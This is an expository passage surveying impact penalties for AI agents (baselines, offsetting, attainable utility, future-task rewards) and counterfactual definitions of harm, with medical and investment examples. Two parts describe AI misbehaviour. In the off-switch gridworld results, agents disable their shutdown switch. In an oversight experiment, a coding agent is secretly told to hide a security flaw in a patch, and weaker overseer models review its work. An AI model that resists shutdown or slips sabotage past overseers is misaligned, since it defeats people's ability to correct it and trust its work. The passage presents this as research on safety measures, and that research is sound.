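Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. They reason that breaking expensive equipment hinders many goals, probably including the one the designer intended. The goals the method uses can even be random. In the box gridworld, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

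Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, which counts only losses, as do the measures of harm that weigh deaths caused by treatment. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which also counts gains. Suppose both vases would have fallen and broken, but the agent catches them. Nothing is lost compared with inaction, so the truncated penalty is 0. The absolute penalty is 3/4, the same as for smashing two vases that would have stayed whole.

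Turner and colleagues had a reason for using a penalty that can count against a rescue, perverse as that seems. They built a gridworld where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Once shut down it can achieve no goals, so disabling the switch lets it achieve many more than inaction would. A truncated difference ignores this gain and lets the agent escape shutdown without penalty, while an absolute difference penalises the gain.

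Krakovna and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this. With the inaction baseline, agents using the truncated version of either measure disabled the switch, while agents using the absolute version left it alone. This result depends on how the gridworld represents shutdown, and it doesn't hold in another gridworld where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

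Turner and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time and tested each version in five gridworlds. Every version in the table below passed the box test and a test in which the agent had to avoid bumping into a person. The last column shows the results of an interference test, in which a pallet is on its way to a person and the agent should not stop it.

| Version | Off-switch | Vase belt | Pallet |
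|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, absolute difference | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state, absolute difference | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction, absolute difference | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction, truncated difference | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction, truncated) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The off-switch result for the starting-state baseline conflicts with that of Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents left the switch alone under the same baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents did so because disabling the switch is irreversible.

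The agent also needs rollouts to pass the off-switch test. After one idle step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so idling once barely reduces its ability to stay on. Turner and colleagues calculate that without rollouts the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. A version of their agent that learned without a simulator, and so had no rollouts, disabled the switch.

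Penalising absolute differences from a baseline discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A penalty on all change would discourage it from doing so. A penalty on the mass of waste, compared with an idle plant, could also favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more oxygen. People therefore still have to specify which differences from the baseline are bad.

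### When doing nothing is unsafe

A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that if doing nothing is the baseline, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. They suggest following the road as the default action instead, but that rule is specific to driving, and they wanted a penalty that would work for any task.

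Lindner and colleagues argue more broadly that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction is often unsafe when a task needs continuous control. Using inaction since the start as the baseline does not always solve this problem, because an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving.

Victoria Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, argues that a baseline should represent what happens by default, not what should happen. In a discussion below Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a reader asked whether an agent should behave differently when the baseline is terrible. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually takes human input specific to the situation. The baseline is there to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. For example, if someone dies while an agent is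 not in use, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

That answer works for the sushi restaurant, where the meal has nothing to do with the agent. It is less convincing for the car, which crashes by default only because the agent is driving. In an earlier definition by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on. In that case a person might be driving, and the coffee would count. But a stepwise baseline starts from the present state, where the agent is already driving, so it can't use this definition.

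The results of inaction can also be hard to predict. In a chaotic world, small movements eventually change the weather, so any action leads to a future that differs in countless ways from the one that would follow from inaction. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, observe that lifting a finger could delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Lindner and colleagues expect a heavy penalty to stop the agent from acting at all in such a world. A light penalty would let it act but might also allow serious damage. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it can foresee more of the differences.

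Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. Moving an arm changes tomorrow's weather, but may leave the chance of a hurricane almost the same. When they wrote, they knew of no penalty that worked this way.

They also object to inaction rollouts, which assume that the agent will do nothing after its next action. If that action is a jump, the rollout contains no plan for the landing. They propose simulating the agent's actual policy instead, so that the penalty reflects what the agent will do.

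### Offsetting that people want

An agent that undoes its own action may be doing something perverse, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or something sensible, such as closing a door behind it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

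With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes an extra action and doesn't reduce the earlier penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent never left and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

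In a more alarming example from Vika, an agent speeds up along a straight road and will then keep moving unless it brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking may even count as a deviation.

A stepwise baseline moves with the agent's own past actions, so harm that the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the baseline. The salesperson in the previous section had a similar problem, since this year's sales set the baseline for next year's bonus. An agent could shift the baseline deliberately, but the baseline also shifts when the agent has no plan to exploit it.

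Vika presents this as a trade-off. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalizing each effect only once, but for the same reason it gives the agent no incentive to cancel a delayed effect. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to cancel delayed effects, but also to put the vase back on the belt. Offsetting is undesirable when the effect is the purpose of the task, as with saving the vase, and desirable when the effect is only a means to it, as with opening the door to get to the shop.

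Her solution is to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the results of the task. The designer rewards the agent at every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once when the agent lifts it. If this reward is larger than the penalty per step, the agent no longer gains by putting the vase back. Where such a reward isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline is then a world in which the vase is already safe.

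Lindner and colleagues make three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage in those states. Many tasks have no point at which they are complete. And an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. If the plan includes both opening and closing the door, closing it reduces the penalty. The agent has no incentive to reverse something it did years ago, which other people may now rely on. But this baseline misses harm that arrives after the period ends, and it still rewards unwanted offsetting within the period.

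### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) base their penalty on one reason to avoid side effects: someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer put flowers in it. The future-task method gives the agent extra reward for tasks it could still do after the current one. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and is worth γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps to reach it.

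On its own, this reward leads to interference. Future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent gains by keeping it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues formally define an incentive to interfere. They remove the reward for the current task, leaving only the extra reward, and compare other policies with a baseline policy that represents the default course of events, such as always doing nothing. If any policy earns more than the baseline, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

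To remove the incentive, they run the baseline policy from the start alongside the agent. If the agent would need *n* steps to reach a goal and would need *n*′ steps from the baseline state, the task is now worth

γ^max(*n*, *n*′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

In the restaurant, a future task that needs the sushi is impossible by default, so *n*′ is infinite and the task is worth 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the sushi. More generally, the minimum can never exceed γⁿ′, and an agent that follows the baseline policy gets exactly γⁿ′ for every task, so no other policy can earn more.

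The truncated penalty for the same goal is

max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ) = γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

The baseline policy runs separately from the start, so the agent can't change γⁿ′. That term cancels in any comparison between two actions, so minimising the penalty is the same as maximising the minimum. In a deterministic environment, the future-task method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. It therefore provides a justification for the older penalty, but it also gives the agent the same incentive to offset.

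In small gridworlds, the method with a baseline policy avoided both interference and side effects. Without the baseline policy, the agent took the sushi every time. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state still pushed the box into the corner. The exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, an agent that used a neural network to estimate the values averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

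Chance complicates the comparison. Suppose a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to let this happen on those occasions and leave the vase intact on the others. The baseline must therefore be what would have happened on this particular occasion, with the same chance events, not an average over all occasions. A structural causal model gives this baseline by holding the noise variables fixed. A programmer can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere.

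### Tests in larger worlds

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid creating or removing cells, and can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. They thought relative reachability and attainable utility were promising but needed more research before use in large, changing worlds.

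Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made attainable utility work in such environments with a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network learned to summarise what the agent saw as one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. To score side effects, they compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. The score therefore used an inaction baseline, although the agent's penalty used a stepwise baseline.

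In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 11% more reward than an otherwise identical agent without it, and caused 61% fewer side effects. On three tasks without random cells, the penalty reduced side effects by 72%, 37% and about 25%, but the agent also earned less reward on the second of these. These scores come from the same levels that the agents trained on. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty much heavier, the agent stopped moving.

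They also tested a penalty for any change from the starting state, which again was adequate only when the environment did not change on its own. On two of the tasks without random cells, it prevented more side effects than attainable utility did but reduced reward. In the task with random cells, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

### A baseline action for language-model agents

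*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to agents built on large language models. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the main agent proposes. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the proposed action differs from its score for a baseline action. After every decision, the system raises the penalty's weight if the action caused harm and lowers it slightly if not, so that the rate of harm approaches a target the user sets.

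Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action, the cautious choice the agent falls back on, causes no harm. Their baseline is closer to Lindner's safe policy than to Krakovna's account of what happens by default. Without the assumption, their guarantee fails, because increasing the penalty pushes the agent towards the baseline action, which may itself be harmful.

The system was tested on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The baseline action was to use the lowest-effort patch, which was never sabotaged. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches.

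| Method | Sabotaged patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of sabotage stayed close to the target, but the gain in solved problems was modest. Picking the most-effort patch in a random one-eleventh of cases, and the baseline in the rest, would also give 5% sabotage and solve about 13.5% of the problems. But someone would have to know the sabotage rate in advance to choose that fraction, while the system adjusts as it goes.

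Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games that score players for ethical violations. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in another. The average reward fell from 54 to 49 in the first and from 435 to 332 in the second.

Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline action on the software problems, such as using the patch with the highest average score from the overseers. With a target of 10%, the sabotage rate was between 9.8% and 11.1% for all four, as expected, because the system adjusts the weight of the penalty until the rate matches the target. They do not report how many problems the agent solved with each baseline, which a poor choice would be more likely to affect.

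## Harm measured against what would have happened otherwise

Whereas side-effect penalties compare states of the world, a definition of harm compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been otherwise. Philosophers call the usual version the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits someone if and only if they would have been worse off without it. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, credits Joel Feinberg with an influential version from 1986. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, addresses five objections to it.

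A historical view of harm compares people with their own earlier state instead of with how they would otherwise have been, much like the starting-state baseline for side effects. The two views differ on a doctor who slows a fatal disease. The patient is worse off than last month but better off than they would have been without the doctor, so this counts as harm only on the historical view.

### From a definition to a number

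Richens and colleagues made the account measurable by naming a default action to stand for "without it" and by using utility to measure how well off someone is. If action *a* led to outcome *y*, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

The average is taken over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about the case. In the two-treatments example, a patient who died after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. For a patient who survived, the harm is 0. Before treating anyone, a doctor can average over both results by multiplying the 0.2 chance of death by 0.5, which gives 0.1, the 10% found earlier.

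Benefit is the mirror image, max(0, actual utility − utility under the default). For any number *x*, max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*. If *x* is the actual utility minus the utility under the default, this means that benefit minus harm equals *x* in every single case. It must then also hold on average:

E[*U* under *a*] − E[*U* under the default] = expected benefit − expected harm

If two actions have the same expected utility and one causes more harm, that action must also bring more benefit by the same amount. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

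To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues define the harm-penalised utility:

*V* = *U* − λ*h*

λ is the agent's harm aversion. Substituting the equation above shows that the agent maximises expected benefit minus (1 + λ) times expected harm, so it accepts one more unit of harm only if it gains at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 3, a death caused by treatment counts four times as much as a death prevented.

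### Three agents and one investment

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number *K* from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

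| Agent | What it maximises | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Return-maximising | Expected return | Multiplies by 20 |
| Risk-averse | Expected return − λ × variance | Multiplies by at least 1.6 if λ is below 0.0031, otherwise cancels |
| Harm-averse | Expected return − λ × expected harm | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, otherwise makes the trade |

The first agent would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. The second agent never makes the trade, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. If λ is 0.0035, for example, the trade scores 110 − 35 = 75, because it has an expected return of $110 and a variance of 10,000. The best multiple, about 1.4, scores 71. Cancelling has no variance and scores 80, so the agent cancels.

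All the variance in the trade comes from the market, and Alice would have faced it anyway. The risk-averse score depends only on the spread of the final returns, so it penalizes the trade for the market's swings and rewards cancelling for removing them. Measuring harm means comparing each option with the untouched investment in the same market, and by that comparison the trade causes no harm. Cancelling costs Alice money whenever the market would have paid more than $80, which happens 58% of the time, and its expected harm is about $51.

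Harm aversion does not replace risk aversion. Each extra multiple of the investment adds $100 to the expected return and only $8.33 to the expected harm, because the investment loses money 16% of the time, so an agent with a harm aversion of 5 would still multiply Alice's investment by 20. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly.

### Why every actual-outcome objective can fail

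Alice could get the trade with an ordinary objective by adding a bonus for that option. Richens and colleagues proved that no fix of this kind works in every environment.

In "Counterfactual Harm", a choice is strictly harmful if another option has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Cancelling Alice's investment is strictly harmful because the trade is expected to pay more and harm less. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never makes such a choice if λ, the weight on harm, is positive, since the other option would score higher. But according to the paper's theorem, for any actual-outcome objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a strictly harmful choice, even if the agent is retrained after the change.

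The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the best outcome of each of the three is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others, so none is better regardless of the outcome. The person's utility function and the default stay the same throughout.

The two treatments show how the proof works. Suppose a designer notices that doctors prefer treatment 1 and subtracts an extra 0.5 for every death under treatment 2. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent also prefers treatment 1. Then the disease or the drug changes, and treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have recovered untreated, and cures everyone else. Its survival rate is still 80%, so it still scores 0.8 and the agent still chooses it, even though it now harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms 10%.

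No actual-outcome objective can be right both before and after the change, because the survival rates stay the same while the less harmful treatment changes. An objective that ranked treatment 2 higher would have been strictly harmful before the change, and one that ranked the treatments equally would have allowed treatment 2. For the general case, Richens and colleagues build an environment in which the actions have equal expected utility, and vary only how often a good outcome under one action coincides with a good outcome under the default.

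The proof works only if the agent chooses between two actions other than the default. An objective that gives 1 point for the default and 0 for any other action also depends only on what happens. It is useless, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The theorem therefore applies to agents that have to depart from the default, or that do so when the alternatives look good enough.

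The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the damaging change is. The proof constructs the change for a given objective, and a different objective would need a different change. A designer who knows which changes are plausible might find an actual-outcome objective that works for all of them.

A harm-averse agent needs more than survival data to do better. These data look the same before and after the change, so an agent that learns only from them could not work out which treatment had become more harmful. The guarantee for harm-penalised utility assumes that the agent has the correct structural causal model both before and after the change. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in complex settings.

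They suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data when the model is unknown. This keeps the agent from causing more harm than its harm aversion allows, but it can make the agent too cautious. The largest possible harm is 20% for both treatments, so an agent with λ = 2 scores each of them at 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, so the agent treats nobody. With the correct model, it would have given treatment 1, which harms no one and saves 30% of patients.

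### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also tried the measure on a model fitted to randomised trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. The model predicts how much a daily dose improves a patient's symptoms. The default is a dose of zero, so a patient is harmed if their symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug.

The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. In a separate comparison, a dose low enough to reduce the expected harm by 90% reduced the average improvement by only 2%. Another dose halved the harm and reduced the improvement by 0.2%.

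A slightly lower dose does much less harm for little loss of benefit because the average response flattens out near the best dose, while differences between patients' responses keep growing with the dose. The last few milligrams add little for the typical patient but leave more patients worse off than they would have been without the drug.

In absolute terms, there was little harm to remove. By the published formula and parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Lowering the dose therefore reduces expected harm by less than 0.005 points (90%) and the average improvement by about 0.2 points (2%). An agent would prefer the lower of the two doses only if its harm aversion were above roughly 45. Richens and colleagues argue that a high value suits medicine, where regulators expect benefits to far outweigh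 harms.

The estimate of harm also depends on the assumption that some of the noise in the model is the same for a given patient at every dose, so it cancels when two doses are compared. If that noise were instead independent at each dose, more patients would do worse on the drug than off it, even though the distribution of results at each dose would not change.

### Later uses of the measure

Some decision-support systems narrow a long list of answers to a few and require an expert to choose from those. This can raise average accuracy, but it does harm when the system removes the right answer and the expert would have chosen it without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) adapted the counterfactual measure of harm to this case in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

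To measure the harm done by a system that narrows the list of answers an expert chooses from, Richens and colleagues would start with an expert who used the system and ask how the same expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues start with an expert working alone and ask what the system would have changed, so they can estimate harm before anyone uses it. They assume that removing wrong answers never makes an expert miss a right answer that is still on the list. Under this assumption, which no experiment can verify, harm occurs exactly when the expert is right alone and the list omits the right answer, and researchers can count those cases. On data from two studies with human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

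Other researchers have extended the measure beyond single decisions. For treatments that continue over time, Richens and colleagues proposed subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at every step, with standard treatment rules as the default. Their formula compares only the immediate rewards, starting from the patient's present condition, so it misses delayed effects, as the simplest stepwise baseline does. For example, a drug might weaken the heart this year and kill the patient next year.

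*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures harm at each step, but it compares any two actions instead of using one fixed default. It calculates how many people would do worse under the action with the better average outcome, and how much they would lose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to a baseline decision within an AI system's internal model, and examines what outsiders can infer about that harm from the system's behaviour.

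### Pre-emption and omission

The comparative account faces two well-known objections. The first is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the damage before a second cause can. Suppose Alice robs Bob, but Eve would have stolen the same things a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's action, so the account implies that she did not harm him.

The problem of omission is that the counterfactual account counts some failures to benefit as harms. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so according to the account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

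The philosopher Ben Bradley thought both problems very serious. He called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Klocksiem later answered the omission problem by distinguishing between there being harm and someone having done harm. On this view, Robin may suffer a harm without Batman having done it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reject this answer in *Doing Harm*, raising three sets of problems for it.

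Richens and colleagues handle omissions through the choice of default action. Batman has no duty to give Robin anything, so the natural default is that he keeps the clubs. He did keep them, so the harm is zero. If Batman worked in a golf shop and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would be harmful.

A path-specific measure of harm handles pre-emption by limiting the comparison to some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice robs Bob, which takes his belongings but also stops Eve from robbing him. The measure replaces Alice's action with the default but leaves Eve doing what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his belongings, so Alice's robbery counts as harm.

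Someone has to decide which effects to include. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same structure:

- Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both dollars.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

In both cases, the best outcome for Bob has a value of 2, the actual outcome 1, and the outcome if Alice had done nothing 0. If we count every effect of Alice's action, she caused no harm, since max(0, 0 − 1) = 0. If we leave out her effect on Eve, she caused a harm of 2 − 1 = 1. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and some philosophers argue that the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues therefore leave out the effect on Eve for the theft but include it for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture.

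This matches the intuitions, but the two cases have identical equations, so the reason for treating them differently must come from outside the model. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that people can tailor the result if they are free to choose the paths, and they ask for a more principled way to choose.

### Harm as causing a bad enough outcome

Beckers and colleagues propose a rival definition with two parts. The first is actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. They use a definition that Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. An event caused an outcome, rather than some alternative outcome, if three conditions hold:

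1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, the alternative outcome would have followed, perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were.
3. No part of the event is superfluous.

The second condition adds to the but-for test by allowing other facts to be held fixed. This addition makes Alice's robbery count as a cause, because if Eve still does not rob Bob and Alice's robbery is removed, Bob keeps his belongings. The path-specific measure gives the same answer, but this definition does not require selecting a path, since any actual facts can be held fixed.

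The second part is a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and caused this outcome rather than a better one. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default utility is his well-being without them, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received a new set every season, the default could be higher, in which case keeping the clubs would harm him.

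Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. A crash is eight seconds away, less than the ten seconds the manufacturer allows drivers to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car still harmed him, because he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, holding fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car.

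However, the car did not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative be no worse for him. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that they disagree about which options belong in the model, but it does not settle who is right.

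Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a number. Compared with one alternative, the harm is

max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − actual utility)

The total harm is the largest value among the alternatives that meet the causal condition. Taking the minimum avoids blaming people for not doing what they could not have done. If a customer has only $5 in cash, leaving $5 does not harm a waiter who normally gets $20, but leaving $1 does $4 of harm.

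Richens and colleagues reply that the definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But the definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, and under that assumption the soldier would have survived if the officer had attempted the rescue. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death and as a harm, even though the officer could not have saved the soldier. Allowing any facts to stay fixed solves the problem of the two robbers, but it also permits comparisons with worlds that no available action would have produced.

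The definition is also hard to compute, because it can require searching through every alternative and every set of facts that could be held fixed, and the time this takes is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues note that even their simple dose model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which makes it impossible to check every possibility.

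### How the default decides the verdict

The two definitions give different results for the two treatments, and the first definition's results also depend on the default. The table shows the share of patients harmed in the model of Richens and colleagues, which treats robustness, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 as independent.

| Measure | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
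|---|---|---|---|
| Richens, default of no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Richens, default of treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Richens, default of treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Beckers, default utility of being cured | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is less harmful in every row except the third, where treatment 2 is the default and so cannot do worse than itself. In the last row, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have lived with treatment 2. Another 4% would have died whichever option the doctor chose, so treatment 1 does not cause their deaths. Treatment 2 harms all 20% of patients who die under it, including those the disease would otherwise have killed, because the treatment killed them first.

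Beckers and colleagues object strongly to the first row, where a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. An agent that only minimised harm would leave everyone untreated rather than give treatment 2, although treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues' agent instead maximises harm-penalised utility, which is 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment, so it prefers treatment 2 when λ is below 3.

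Another objection concerns a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the prescription counts as harmless under this measure. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and choosing it does not imply that it is harmless. Someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug instead.

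Choosing a default utility takes the same kind of judgement. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that cures them completely but might kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 1%. If the default utility is full health, medication causes an expected harm of about 0.5 and surgery at most 0.01, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default utility is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.005, so the recommendation changes to medication even though the treatments and their risks are the same.

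The philosopher Alastair Norcross concluded that only comparative statements about harm are correct. On his view, an act can leave someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but it does not simply harm them. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard view that an act can simply harm someone. Richens and colleagues side with Norcross on this point, since they regard "was this action harmful?" as ambiguous until someone names the comparison.

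## The dispute over minimising counterfactual harm

Some statisticians think doctors should not compare a patient's result with what would have happened otherwise, whatever the default. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor should find out how often similar patients recover with and without a treatment, and choose the option with the higher recovery rate. If more than two outcomes are possible, the doctor should compare average utilities. Dawid and Senn doubt that a treated patient has a definite untreated outcome, since that would require everything to be settled in advance. Even then, they add, a doctor who cannot know the untreated outcome cannot use it.

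Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, turn this position into a rival definition of harm. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment whose expected utility is lower than the alternative's, given what is known about the patient. Trials can measure the average utility under each option. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse than they would have done otherwise, as 10% of patients do under treatment 2 in the two-treatments example. Treatment 2 causes no interventionist harm compared with no treatment, because it raises average survival.

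Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often takes the interventionist approach, asking whether a doctor who exposed a patient to a risk took due care. If trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor can take due care while prescribing either, even though some patients would have lived only with the other. Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach, but most of their arguments count against the counterfactual one.

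### Fewer survivors under a harm-averse rule

Much of the dispute concerns an invented drug for a deadly disease. It comes from Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, who defend counterfactual reasoning. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. Using a second source of data, Mueller and Pearl work out how many men the drug saves and how many it kills:

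| Type of patient | Share of men | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives only if treated | 49% | Lives | Dies |
| Lives only if untreated | 21% | Dies | Lives |
| Dies either way | 30% | Dies | Dies |
| Total surviving | | 49% | 21% |

Suppose a death caused by the drug counts three times as much as a death prevented. Treating 100 men then scores 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, so a harm-averse doctor withholds the drug, and 28 more men die than if everyone had taken it. Dawid and Senn, who work through this case, find it difficult to regard that result as ethical. In general, more people die whenever a rule picks an option other than the one with the best survival rate, given the available information.

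The defenders reply that it matters who dies as well as how many. Mueller and Pearl describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on who dies, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They argue that if it also relieved pain, everyone would accept the harmless version, but the other version would deter people with bearable pain, although someone in agony might take the risk.

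It is not obvious that the second version should frighten patients. A patient who doesn't know their own type has a 10% chance of dying whether they take either version or neither. The second version is worse for that patient only if being killed by a drug is worse than dying of the disease, so the reply depends on that judgement. Many people do feel that it is worse, and doctors may have their own reasons for not wanting to cause a death.

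Sarvet and Stensrud object that nobody can observe which type a patient was, so a patient could never find out how well a decision turned out by the counterfactual standard, and no government could check whether a policy had achieved its aim. They also question the unequal weights. Withholding the drug from a man it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a man it would save. A rule that gives more weight to the first treats killing as worse than letting die.

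### Whether trials miss harm that counterfactuals reveal

In Mueller and Pearl's example, the trial results for men and women are the same. They add a survey of what happened when people could choose for themselves:

| Per 100 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug and lived | 49 of 70 | 19 of 70 |
| Avoided the drug and lived | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Would live if everyone took the drug (trial) | 49 | 49 |
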